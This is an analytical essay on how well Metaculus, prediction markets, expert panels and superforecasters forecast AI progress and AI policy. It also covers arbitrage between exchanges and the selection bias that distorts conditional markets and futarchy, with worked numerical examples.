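The earlier slide is a better candidate for underreaction. Andrews and Farboodi describe the rise in the 2040 question's forecast in the first half of 2022 as nearly monotonic, meaning it hardly ever reversed. The movement test picks up long climbs in small steps. If a forecast goes from 60% to 95% one point at a time, the squared moves add up to 0.0035, compared with an expected total of 0.19. Someone watching such a climb could have made a better forecast just by extending it.

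A few large jumps in the same direction would be weaker evidence of bias, because a few real surprises could cause them. Showing that forecasters are biased takes many independent surprises. The spring 2022 models, ChatGPT and GPT-4 may have been less independent than they look, because they all reflected the continued improvement of language models as they got bigger.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) gives a similar example. In early 2025, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI timelines, didn't know whether the faster progress seen since 2024 would last, so he set many of his forecasts about halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one. The fast trend continued. He had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% a year early and 94% by September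 2026. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% by the end of 2025.

A forecast halfway between two equally likely outcomes can be sensible, but whichever one occurs, the forecast will be wrong in the same direction on every benchmark. Todd also admits that he misjudged how benchmark scores rise. They tend to follow a curve on which going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%, but he had expected that much progress to raise a score from 10% to only about 12%. He says he had corrected both problems by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. By his account, the misses were due partly to bad luck and partly to underreaction.

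Metaculus' date for general AI moved later for much of the time that AI was beating these forecasts. This wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the question requires a robot to assemble a model car, and mathematics and coding scores are weak evidence of that ability. But many individual forecasters who defined AGI without robots also pushed their dates back in 2025. FutureSearch compared the published forecasts of about a dozen people and groups and found that everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved to an earlier date.

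Metaculus forecasts took longer to shift. The general-AI median was about the same in June 2026 as in February, and the weak-AI median, which doesn't depend on robots either, moved slightly later between March and June. Both then moved sharply earlier. Different criteria may explain some of the delay, but many forecasters may also not have updated their predictions yet.

### Slow medians and stale forecasts

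An aggregate can move predictably even if every person in it is rational. Suppose 100 forecasters all say 2033, and a new model convinces them all that the answer is 2030, but only ten a week update their forecasts. With equal weights, the median stays at 2033 for the first four weeks, moves halfway to 2030 after the fifth, and reaches 2030 after the sixth. If the forecasters start with a range of dates, the median moves more gradually. In both cases, someone who had read about the model could have predicted the change, because the martingale rule applies to current beliefs and the median includes forecasts that people no longer believe.

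Metaculus gives more weight to recent forecasts, which shortens the delay but doesn't remove it. On a market, traders could profit from a predictable slide, and their trades could end it. A Metaculus forecaster who notices one can only add one forecast to about 1,900 others, and won't get a final score until the question resolves.

One forecast that does look stale is on a related question, about when a government-scale project to build AGI, like the Manhattan or Apollo projects, will begin. In the latest reading, the 25th percentile was 10 July 2026, a date that had already passed. It would be hard to launch such a project without anyone noticing, so most of that quarter of the probability probably belonged to people who hadn't returned to the question. (A few may have thought that an existing programme qualified.)

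New forecasters also move the median. The weak question had about 20 forecasters at the start and 747 by the time of The Decoder's article, so the two medians come from very different crowds. Between February and August 2025, the number of people who had forecast general AI rose from 1,499 to 1,741, while the median lengthened by more than two years. The 242 newcomers were 14% of the total and probably had more than 14% of the weight, because their forecasts were newer. 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus attracts people who are unusually interested in AI. A famous release might bring in more of these enthusiasts or a broader public with longer timelines, and the published medians don't show which.

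### Herding and copying from AI models

Forecasters may also copy one another. Metaculus hides the crowd's median at first and normally reveals it at the time set for "spot" scores, which for the AGI questions was two days after they opened. Nearly everyone who has forecast AGI there could therefore see the median before making a forecast.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites research that found that seeing other people's estimates can make a crowd less diverse and less accurate. A newcomer who knows little about AI may still do well to stay close to the median, but when forecasters do this, their errors stop cancelling out. Spiro puts the usual correlation between human forecasters' errors at 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.2, averaging 1,900 forecasters reduces error no more than averaging five independent ones. Metaculus could measure anchoring directly by hiding the median from a random half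 of the people who return after a major release and comparing the two groups.

Spiro examined whether Metaculus forecasters began to copy language models after ChatGPT appeared, using 179 yes/no questions on various subjects, all open both before and after the launch. For each question, Spiro compared the last community forecast before November 2022 with the first one after 1 February 2023, then asked three later models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to forecast the same question.

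The community tended to move towards the models' answers, with a correlation of 0.20, but this could be because both were moving towards the truth. When Spiro controlled for the actual outcome, the remaining effect was small and not statistically significant. If the models were 40 points above the community, the community would move an estimated one point or so towards them, with a 95% interval from one point away to three points towards.

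This is weak evidence that forecasters weren't copying. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and Spiro calculates that it would need about 500 questions to have a good chance. None of the three models it used existed in February 2023, and anyone who consulted ChatGPT that winter was using a much weaker model that may have given different answers. Some of the later models had probably also seen the outcomes in their training data, which makes it harder to tell whether forecasts moved towards the models' answers or towards the correct ones.

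Forecasters now have much more reason to copy AI forecasts. On Spiro's full set of 568 questions, the community's Brier score was 0.084 and the best model's was 0.161, so copying would have made most forecasts worse. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that by November 2026, AI forecasting systems were matching or beating top human forecasters on standard questions. People who copy these systems today may improve their own scores while adding very little to the crowd's knowledge. In Spiro's data, the three models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so averaging their forecasts was worth about as much as 1.2 independent forecasters.

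## Comparisons between platforms, expert surveys and superforecasters

On 24 March 2026, traders on both Polymarket and Kalshi gave Anthropic's Claude a 97% chance of being the top-ranked AI model at the end of the month, according to PredictMarketCap's *The AI Race According to Prediction Markets* (2026), an article on a price-tracking site. Traders on the two platforms could easily agree because there was a clear leader and only a week left.

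Prices for later dates are harder to compare. PredictMarketCap found xAI, the maker of Grok, at 11% on Kalshi for December and 5.2% on Polymarket for June. It suggested that Kalshi's traders had more faith in Elon Musk, but the Kalshi contract gave xAI six more months to catch up.

Some listed prices are hardly forecasts. On 29 July, Orrery's *Will xAI have the best AI model at the end of December* showed Polymarket's year-end contracts at 12 cents for Google, 9 for OpenAI and 3 for xAI. Trading in the OpenAI contract totaled $194, and an untraded placeholder, "Company B", was listed at 50 cents. In *Best AI at the end of 2026?*, another tracking site, Prediction Hunt, reported a 0.0% spread between platforms and a broad consensus on the odds, but its data came from only one platform.

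Polymarket's and Kalshi's "best model" contracts differ even when they settle on the same date. Polymarket traders bet on companies, while Kalshi traders bet on individual models. Both exchanges use Arena's text leaderboard with style control off, but Kalshi checks it at 10 a.m. Eastern time and Polymarket at noon, and they break ties differently. In 12 of the 15 months listed in DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026), the winning model on Kalshi came from the winning company on Polymarket. In the other three, July, September and October 2026, Polymarket paid out on Anthropic or Google while every Kalshi contract settled No, because Kalshi had not listed the model that won.

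(DeFi Rate's figures also put Polymarket's volume in these markets at about $110 million from August 2025 to February 2026. That is more than four times what Dan Schwarz counted over a longer period, so the two must be counting differently, and AI's share of trading may be larger than Schwarz's figures imply.)

Question wording makes the biggest difference in forecasts about AGI. In June 2026, Kalshi traders gave a 71% chance that some company would announce AGI before 2030, according to Solflare. Interpolating between the Metaculus quartiles for that month gives about a 30% chance of general AI by the same date. The two forecasts don't conflict, because the Metaculus question requires a robot that can assemble a model car, while the Kalshi question requires only an announcement. Prices are close when the wording is similar. Kalshi traders gave a 15% chance in April that OpenAI would announce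 AGI before 2027, and the Polymarket price in May was 14 cents, which implies a chance of about 14%.

### When a price gap is free money

If YES costs 40 cents on one exchange and NO on the same event costs 55 cents on another, a trader can buy both for 95 cents and make 5 cents whatever happens, because one of them must pay $1. This is arbitrage, and if enough people do it, the price gap closes.

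Fees reduce the profit. Le gives Kalshi's fee for *C* contracts at price *p* as 0.07 × *C* × *p*(1 − *p*), rounded up. If the NO shares are on Kalshi, 100 of them cost $55 plus a fee of $1.74. If the other exchange charges nothing, the whole position costs $96.74 and returns $100, a gain of 3.4%. That is an excellent return on a contract that settles in a month, but for one on AGI before 2030, bought in December 2026, it is about 1.1% a year before any interest on the positions. The trade also requires both prices to be actual offers to sell, not midpoints between bids and offers.

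The gain is certain only if the two contracts settle on the same condition. On 24 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's text leaderboard with a score of 1,539, ahead of two other Google models, Argon at 1,528 and Neon at 1,523. At invented prices, a trader might buy YES on Carbon at Kalshi for 40 cents and NO on Google at Polymarket for 55 cents, thinking the two contracts cover every outcome. The table shows what that pair and its reverse would pay in December.

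| First on the leaderboard | YES on Carbon and NO on Google | NO on Carbon and YES on Google |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon at both checks | $1 | $1 |
| Another Google model at both checks | $0 | $2 |
| Another company's model at both checks | $1 | $1 |
| Carbon at 10 a.m., another company's model at noon | $2 | $0 |
| Another company's model at 10 a.m., a Google model at noon | $0 | $2 |

If Argon or Neon overtakes Carbon, the first pair loses everything. Ignoring changes between the two checks, a 3.3% chance of that is enough to eliminate the expected profit. The second pair is much safer because Carbon can't win without Google winning too, but it can still fail if the lead changes in the two hours between the checks.

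### Gaps between exchanges

In *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) used language models to match contracts across more than 100,000 events on ten real-money platforms. About 6% of the events had an equivalent or logically related contract on another platform. Even in the busiest of these markets, prices were typically 2% to 4% away from where they should have been, after accounting for trading costs.

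In the weeks before the 2024 US presidential election, the price gap between Polymarket and Kalshi averaged about 3 cents after costs and at times stayed as high as 7. Polymarket was to settle when the major news networks called the race, and Kalshi when the winner was inaugurated. A trader who bought Donald Trump on Polymarket and bet against him on Kalshi would be paid by one of the platforms whether or not he won, but might have had to wait until January for the money.

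Matching contracts across platforms is error-prone. Kalshi's market on New York's highest temperature used a weather station in Central Park, while Polymarket's used one at LaGuardia Airport. Both the software and the human checker missed the difference.

Gebele and Matthes also simulated a trader who always took the highest-yielding match available and held it until it settled. Over 800 days and 15 trades, the trader's money grew about thirteenfold. That is an average gain of about 19% per trade, far more than the typical gap. The simulation doesn't show how much money those markets could have absorbed, so it may be a poor guide to what a large trader could earn.

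Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang also found that prices for identical contracts diverged across exchanges, in a study of more than 2,500 political markets during the last five weeks of the 2024 campaign. Some of these gaps may exist only because slower exchanges haven't yet caught up with faster ones. Aktuğ and Torul (2026) used a standard measure of price discovery, or where new information first affects prices, and found that Polymarket and the British exchange Betfair together accounted for nearly 85% of it among nine betting venues.

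The need to wait for settlement seems to be a large part of the reason arbitrageurs don't close the remaining price gaps between platforms. *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) examines arbitrage among linked outcomes on Polymarket, where traders can exchange certain sets of NO shares for cash before settlement. It estimates total profits of $1.12 million, of which only $32,000 came from positions that traders had to hold until settlement. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, 2025) uses a broader definition and puts arbitrage profits within Polymarket at $40 million. Traders can't exchange Polymarket shares for Kalshi shares, so anyone arbitraging between the two platforms has to wait for settlement unless prices converge early enough to sell.

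Traders can't arbitrage between Metaculus and a prediction market, because Metaculus has no contracts to trade. If Metaculus forecasters give an event a 60% chance and a YES share on Kalshi costs 44 cents, someone who trusts Metaculus can buy the share, but they are making a bet with no second position to cover a loss. Manifold has prices, but they are in play money, so a profit there doesn't offset a loss on Kalshi.

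Gaps between Metaculus or Manifold and the real-money exchanges can last until the event itself. Just before the 2024 election, Metaculus and Manifold gave Trump about a 50% chance of winning, while the real-money markets gave him about 60%. In Astral Codex Ten's *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced*, Scott Alexander wrote that he had been 90% confident that Metaculus was right and Polymarket wrong, and that Trump's win lowered his confidence only to 88%. A change that small is correct, because Polymarket had given the result only 1.2 times as much probability as Metaculus. It takes many such disagreements to show which platform is better.

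### The same words, different dates

Selected panels often give much later dates for AGI than Metaculus does. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a Longitudinal Expert AI Panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a survey of the panel conducted between 20 April and 11 May. AI Impacts, a research group, ran the best-known large survey of AI researchers in 2023. The non-profit AI Digest ran a third survey to collect forecasts for 2025, using the same definition of human-level machine intelligence as the AI Impacts survey. Epoch AI later reviewed the AI Digest survey.

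| Who | When | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus community | June 2026 | One system passes four tests, including a two-hour Turing test and assembling a model car | February 2033 |
| Metaculus community | October 2026 | Same | November 2030 |
| Institute's experts | April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that a commercial AI beats a 90th-percentile professional on 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical job, for at most five times the cost of human labour | 2050, if before 2100 |
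| Institute's superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers | 2023 | Unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2047 |
| AI Digest respondents | Survey on 2025 | Same as for AI researchers | 2030 |

The Metaculus community's forecast and that of the institute's experts were seventeen years apart last spring, but they were answering different questions, so the gap doesn't show that either was wrong. A system could pass all four Metaculus tests and still be worse than a good accountant at much of the accountant's job. The panel's definition requires no robot, but it covers every desk job and sets a limit on cost. Whether an AI meets it also depends on what other panelists will say, so someone who expects such an AI in 2040 might answer 2045 if they think their colleagues will be slow to admit it. The institute has had trouble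 with questions of this type before. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanks the institute for revising its first report after readers pointed out that it had misdescribed one such question.

The panel's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which makes them earlier than unconditional forecasts would be. The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving by then. Multiplying this by the conditional forecasts gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the unconditional median would be around 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine medians from two separate answers. By contrast, Metaculus forecasters gave a 75% chance of general AI by October 2036.

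The last two rows of the table are a better comparison because they use the same definition. AI researchers gave an even chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2047, while half of AI Digest's respondents expected it by 2030. The surveys were a year or more apart, and AI improved a lot in between, but most of the difference probably comes from who answered. AI Digest recruited its 421 respondents mainly through posts on X and its newsletter. Three quarters of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, above 10%.

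A panel's median also does not show how much its members disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### Scores where the answer is known

In 2022, before it set up its panel, the institute brought together 169 experts and superforecasters for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They forecast and debated in four stages over four months, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023). Participants estimated the chance that an AI would achieve gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and an AI did so in July 2025. The superforecasters had given it a 2.3% chance and the domain experts 8.6%, according to a post by the Forecasting Research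 Institute (2025).

Both groups did badly, with Brier scores of 0.95 and 0.84, but the experts gave the outcome 3.7 times as much probability. Given this one result, someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to be the better judges of AI should now be about 79% confident that the experts are better. That is much stronger evidence than the 2024 election gave about Polymarket. Being an expert didn't guarantee a good forecast, since Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who have both worked on AI for years, had given the same event probabilities that differed by a factor of at least two.

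The superforecasters have since moved closer to the experts. In 2025 and 2026, the institute asked its panel to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards rank at 7 and electricity at 8. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. On some questions the superforecasters now expect faster progress than the experts do. For example, they predicted that AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while the experts predicted 2030.

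Both groups may still be underestimating how fast AI is improving. They expected the longest tasks that AI could do with 80% success to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026, up from an hour and a half when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached three hours and six minutes.

AI Digest's respondents had a mixed record on 2025:

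| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
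| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good. OpenAI's o3 had raised the FrontierMath score to 24% around the time of the survey, but a forecast within a point of the final figure was still impressive. Benjamin Todd, for comparison, expected only 32% a year later. Respondents did worse on events outside the laboratory. They expected revenue to reach about half its actual level, partly because the survey gave them an out-of-date starting figure. Epoch AI estimates that tripling the correct starting figure would still have produced only $19.2 billion.

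They also put the probability that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose, so their Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% each time. Three closely related questions are too few to show much about their accuracy.

The survey can't show whether crowds forecast better than experts, because no panel of superforecasters or established researchers answered it. Within the crowd, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 gave more aggressive forecasts than the rest but were about equally accurate. Those with later dates did slightly better, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Accuracy about next year's benchmarks therefore gives little reason to prefer either group's dates for human-level AI.

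Metaculus also pays professional forecasters. A Metaculus chart in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* shows them well ahead of the site's ordinary users. The chart covers questions in general, so their lead may be larger or smaller on AI questions.

Short contests are weak evidence here too. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which had about fifty questions, humans came first and second and a bot from the start-up Preseen came third. Partway through the summer cup, only two humans and two bots from the spring top ten were in the top ten again, and Preseen's bot had fallen to 40th.

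### Whom to trust on AI

Supporters of open crowds can point out that a market's prices can be right even if its traders aren't typical. In data that Kalshi gave Crane and Strumpf, 86% of its 2024 election traders were men and half were under 30, yet its prices on the presidential race were more accurate than the poll-based forecasts. People who made a single trade put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris. But 93% of the volume came from people with more than 100 trades, and which way they bet was unrelated to the politics of where they lived.

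That defence is weaker for Metaculus. On an exchange, someone who trades hundreds of times can outweigh a crowd of enthusiasts, and has a financial reason to do so. The Metaculus median does not weight forecasters by track record, so if people who expect AGI soon are more likely to sign up, the median date will be earlier, and nobody can profit by correcting it.

Domain experts may notice things that outsiders miss, such as a training method that is starting to work, and the Olympiad result is consistent with this. Astral Codex Ten makes the broader claim that AI experts, including many people in the AI safety movement, have outperformed superforecasters on the future of AI. But experts are a self-selected group, since people who think AI will soon transform the world are more likely to work on it. Studies also define "expert" differently. The experts in METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI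 Acceleration* (2025) were eight people who specialise in forecasting AI, alongside ten superforecasters, while the institute's panel includes economists and policy researchers.

Superforecasters are the only one of these groups selected for accuracy, and their records usually come from many questions. Most of those questions were about elections, wars and similar events over a year or so. A habit that helps with such questions, such as assuming that things will change slowly, may have made their forecasts on the Olympiad question less accurate.

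To separate skill from self-selection, researchers would need to ask every group the same questions on the same day. They could draw AI researchers at random from people who publish at major conferences, pay them enough that most reply, and check whether those who answered only after several reminders predicted later dates. The questions should include dozens that resolve within a year and cover revenue, laws and accidents as well as benchmarks.

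Metaculus could run part of this test with data it already has by publishing separate median dates for general AI from users with good records on resolved AI questions, users with poor records, and users who have forecast only AGI. If the AGI-only users' median were years earlier than that of the users with good records, self-selection would be a likely reason for the gap between Metaculus and the panels. If the users with good records also said 2030, self-selection would be a much weaker explanation.

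## AI policy markets and conditional markets

Markets on AI policy have begun to build a track record, though a short one, because it is much easier to judge whether an AI bill has become law than whether AGI has arrived. The best-known case is SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models take steps against catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047: Our Side of the Story* recounts that the bill passed the State Assembly 49 to 15 and the State Senate 29 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

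California governors veto about 15% of the bills that reach them, but Manifold traders at one point put the chance of a veto for this bill at about 50%. In a forum discussion, *Why do people think there's a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, one commenter guessed 80%, partly because Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the US House, had denounced the bill. Another put the chance at 60% but had bet more on a veto than that belief justified, as an "emotional hedge", which is a bet on the outcome you fear so that you at least win something if it happens. If many of the bill's supporters did the same, the market price overstated the chance of a veto.

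An undated snapshot of Manifold's *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* shows a 77% chance of a veto, 17% of a signature and 6% of neither, in which case the bill would still have become law. The total chance of the bill becoming law was therefore 23%, close to the 23% and 26% on two other Manifold markets on the same question. The snapshot also shows a 61% chance for SB 942, a bill on identifying AI-generated content. Newsom signed SB 942 on 19 September, so the prices probably date from at least ten days before he vetoed SB 1047.

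The second big test was a clause that House Republicans added to a federal budget bill in May 2025, which would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. It would have halted more than 1,000 state bills, according to *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (Tene, 2025). Fortune (2025) reported at the time that the clause was unlikely to pass the Senate. On 1 July, the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

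Prediction markets should reward specialised knowledge, such as an understanding of Senate procedure. On Manifold, a trader betting against the moratorium complained that its backers didn't understand that procedure. Budget bills need only a simple majority but can't include provisions that have little to do with the budget, and other bills usually need 60 votes.

It is hard to tell how early forecasters as a group expected the result. The probability was 1% in a snapshot of Manifold's *10 year moratorium on any regulation on AI through Budget reconciliation bill?* (2025) and 3% in one of Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025), but both snapshots are undated and either could be from after the vote. Metaculus opened a question on the moratorium (2025) only the day before the Senate acted, and 19 people forecast on it.

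These questions also had different rules for what counted as a moratorium. Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the clause so that states would lose federal broadband money if they regulated AI. Good Judgment Open would have counted that as a moratorium. The Manifold market at 1% would have counted it only if the penalty was so severe that no state would realistically regulate AI. The vote was so lopsided that this difference didn't lead to a dispute.

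| Question | Venue | Traders | Volume | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 becomes law | Polymarket | 519 | $554,000 | No |
| Newsom's decision on SB 1047 (before the veto) | Manifold | 35 | Ṁ23,000 | Veto |
| Federal moratorium by 14 July 2025 | Manifold | 61 | Ṁ120,000 | No |
| California AI safety law in 2025 | Manifold | 17 | Ṁ5,700 | Yes |

The first row comes from *Will California pass SB 1047 AI safety bill*, and the last two come from Manifold's *Federal AI preemption provision passes by July 14, 2025?* (2025) and *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?*.

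The Polymarket contract on SB 1047 was large for a policy market. In Asterisk, Dan Schwarz counted 1,710 markets on policy outcomes, with a total volume of $1.42 billion, and their median volume rose from $24,000 to $30,000 during 2025. But traders put $145 million on whether the United States would ban TikTok, about 260 times as much as on SB 1047. Polymarket's *US enacts AI safety bill in 2025* drew nearly as many traders as SB 1047 but only $110,000 in volume. Its title was misleading, because a law that kept AI systems from dealing with customers would have been enough to resolve it YES.

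Only SB 1047 and SB 942 have prices that clearly predate the decision. Traders were on the right side of 50% both times, and their prices gave the two results a joint probability of 47%, compared with 25% for coin tosses. The results were therefore about 1.9 times as likely under the traders' prices as under chance, which is very weak evidence of skill. It would take roughly 40 independent decisions to tell whether events priced at 77% happen 77% of the time or only 60%, and these two aren't fully independent because the bills reached the same governor in the same month.

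Manifold's market *Federal AI preemption passes by January 3, 2027?* (2025) is about to end. In an undated snapshot, 13 traders had put the chance at 24%. An executive order won't count as passage.

### Betting on what a law would do

Conditional markets forecast what would happen if a bill passed, which is meant to help people decide whether it should. A forecast that the bill will fail doesn't help with that decision. While SB 1047 was pending, Manifold traders gave a 12% chance that, if it passed, at least two AI organisations would move substantial operations out of California and blame the bill. In a second Manifold market, 13 traders bet on whether the bill, if passed, would "cover" models or fine-tuned models from more than 10 organisations in 2029. After the veto, the second market resolved N/A, so Manifold cancelled every trade and returned the stakes.

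Conditional markets cancel all trades if their condition isn't met, which makes their prices conditional. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a serious AI accident happens, on condition that an AI law passes, and it costs 12 cents. If the law fails, buyers get their 12 cents back. They win or lose money only if the law passes, so 12 cents is a fair price if they think an accident would be 12% likely in that case. A second market, on condition that the law fails, gives a price for comparison.

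Under *futarchy*, a system Hanson proposed, voters would decide what they wanted and how to measure it, and the government would adopt a policy when prices in such markets implied that it would improve that measure. Hanson has also suggested more modest uses. Notes from Open Philanthropy (2014) describe how an aid agency could fund whichever projects traders expect to reduce deaths most. They also describe markets on the share price of each Fortune 500 company, conditional on whether its chief executive leaves in the next quarter.

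### How a good law can look harmful

Suppose 30% of years are dangerous, perhaps because companies are rushing to release powerful models, and the rest are calm. Legislators notice the danger, so an AI law passes in 80% of dangerous years and 20% of calm ones. The law halves the risk of an accident, from 40% to 20% in a dangerous year and from 10% to 5% in a calm one.

| Year | Law | How often | Accident risk | Accident in this kind of year |
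|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | Yes | 24% | 20% | 4.8% |
| Dangerous | No | 6% | 40% | 2.4% |
| Calm | Yes | 14% | 5% | 0.7% |
| Calm | No | 56% | 10% | 5.6% |

The law passes in 38% of years, and 5.5% of all years have both the law and an accident, so the market conditional on the law should show 5.5/38, or 14.5%. Another 8% of all years have an accident without the law, so the market conditional on no law should show 8/62, or 12.9%. Both prices are correct, but anyone who reads the difference between them as the law's effect will conclude that the law makes accidents more likely.

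Of the years with the law, 63% are dangerous, compared with 10% of the years without it. A legislator needs to compare the risk if the law passed every year, which is 9.5%, with the risk if it never passed, which is 19%.

Hanson's 2002 slides, *Conditional Markets*, list "decision selection bias" among the potential problems. A 2015 post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, worked through an example about a presidential election. The argument became widely known through the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, who wrote *Prediction market does not imply causation* in 2022 and wrote about the subject again in 2025 because the first post had convinced almost nobody.

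### Dynomight's coins

In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight compares conditional prices to medical statistics. People with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomized trials of vitamin D find at most a small benefit.

Dynomight argues that letting the market make the decision also fails, even though no legislator's hidden reasons can then affect it. Suppose someone will flip one of two coins, and a contract on each pays $1 for heads. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59% chance that it always lands heads. The person flips the coin whose contract costs more when trading ends, and everyone who traded the other contract gets a refund.

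Coin A is slightly better, but a sensible trader will pay more for coin B because other traders may find out whether it always lands heads or always lands tails. If it always lands heads, they will bid up the price, the flip will go ahead and the contract will pay $1. If it always lands tails, the price will collapse and the trader will get a refund.

Changing the payouts doesn't help, as Dynomight shows with a short proof. In the proof's example, two traders agree that a coin has a 50% chance of being chosen and an 80% chance of landing heads if it is. If the market rejects the coin, one thinks it would land heads 10% of the time and the other 40%, so their overall estimates are 45% and 60%. But they expect the same payouts, because all bets are cancelled if the coin is rejected. They should therefore bid the same amount, and no formula can recover their different beliefs from those bids.

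Manifold user Bolton Bailey ran the two-coin example as a real market and promised to reveal coin B's nature a day before it closed. Traders pushed coin B to 90%, according to Manifold's newsletter, *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*. Another user added derivative markets on both coins, but the gap remained.

### Hanson's reply

Hanson accepts that these prices are badly biased and that acting on them would be a mistake. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, he argues that the bias arises only when a decision uses information that arrived after traders set the price. In Bailey's market, for instance, prices were no longer misleading at the close, because by then everyone knew what coin B was.

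Dynomight gives a harder case, in which a random number from 1 to 30 is drawn each day. If the number is 1, the market closes and its prices immediately determine the decision. If it is 2, everyone learns the nature of coin B. Otherwise, nothing happens. Traders can't know whether the decision will come before they learn about coin B.

The two events are equally likely to come first. Out of 100 markets in which coin B is trading above coin A, the decision therefore comes first in an average of 50, and coin B is flipped in all of them. In the other 50, the information comes first, and coin B is flipped only if it always lands heads, which happens 29.5 times on average. That makes 79.5 flips and 59 heads, so the contract's fair price is 74 cents.

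Choosing coin B over coin A lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point here, but the same bias can lead to much worse choices. If coin B had only a 45% chance of always landing heads, its contract would still be worth 62 cents, more than coin A's 60. Half the time, the market would choose coin B, with its 45% chance of heads, over coin A, with 60%. This is a counterexample to a commenter's argument on Dynomight's post that the bias distorts prices but not the choice of the best option, because traders overpay only for options that are unlikely to win. That argument holds only if the information reliably arrives before the decision.

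Hanson's remedy is to treat each moment when a decision could be made as a separate decision. Just before each one, traders would bet on coin A, coin B, or waiting. A bet on coin B would stand only if that coin was chosen at that moment. No news could arrive between the bet and the decision, so a 45% coin would trade at 45 cents.

For an AI law, that means opening a market shortly before a scheduled final vote and making it conditional on the result of that vote, rather than on whether the law passes by the end of the year. If traders know by then that the year is dangerous, the prices will be 20% with the law and 40% without it. In a calm year, they will be 5% and 10%. In both cases, the prices correctly show that the law halves the risk.

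Good timing isn't enough if legislators know something traders don't, such as the contents of a classified briefing or a company's private test results. The prices would then stay at 14.5% and 12.9% until the decision. Hanson wants people with such information to be able to trade on it. That would work in theory, but an official who did so might face charges like those in the Maduro case.

### Deciding at random

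Randomisation also deals with secret information. In *Decision Selection Bias*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson describes a decision-maker who commits to rolling two dice and, if both show a one, tossing a coin to settle the policy. Traders' bets count only if the coin is tossed. The coin toss doesn't depend on whether the year is dangerous, so in the AI example the prices would be the correct 9.5% and 19%.

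This makes Dynomight's proof inapplicable, because the proof assumes that a rejected option never goes ahead. It would also do surprisingly little harm in the example, where the overall accident risk is 13.5% when legislators choose and 14.25% when the coin does. But a bet conditional on the law stands only once in 72 times, so a trader who would make $100 on a bet that stood can expect $1.39, which won't pay for much research. A legislature would also have to accept that dice could pass a law it opposed.

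Hanson therefore suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that would otherwise pass, because failing to make a change usually does less harm than making a bad one. A reader asked whether the market would have to be conditional on the rejection being random, and the AI example shows why it would. If the market combines random and ordinary rejections, its estimate of the risk without the law rises only from 12.9% to 13.4%, still below the 14.5% with the law. If traders bet only on random rejections, the estimate is 28.9%, twice the figure with the law. This comparison is fair because the law is randomly rejected in the same mix of dangerous and calm years as it is passed.

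It measures the law's effect in years when legislators would want to pass it, which is arguably what they need to know. But those random rejections would happen in only 1.9% of years, so most bets would still be refunded.

### Betting on later prices

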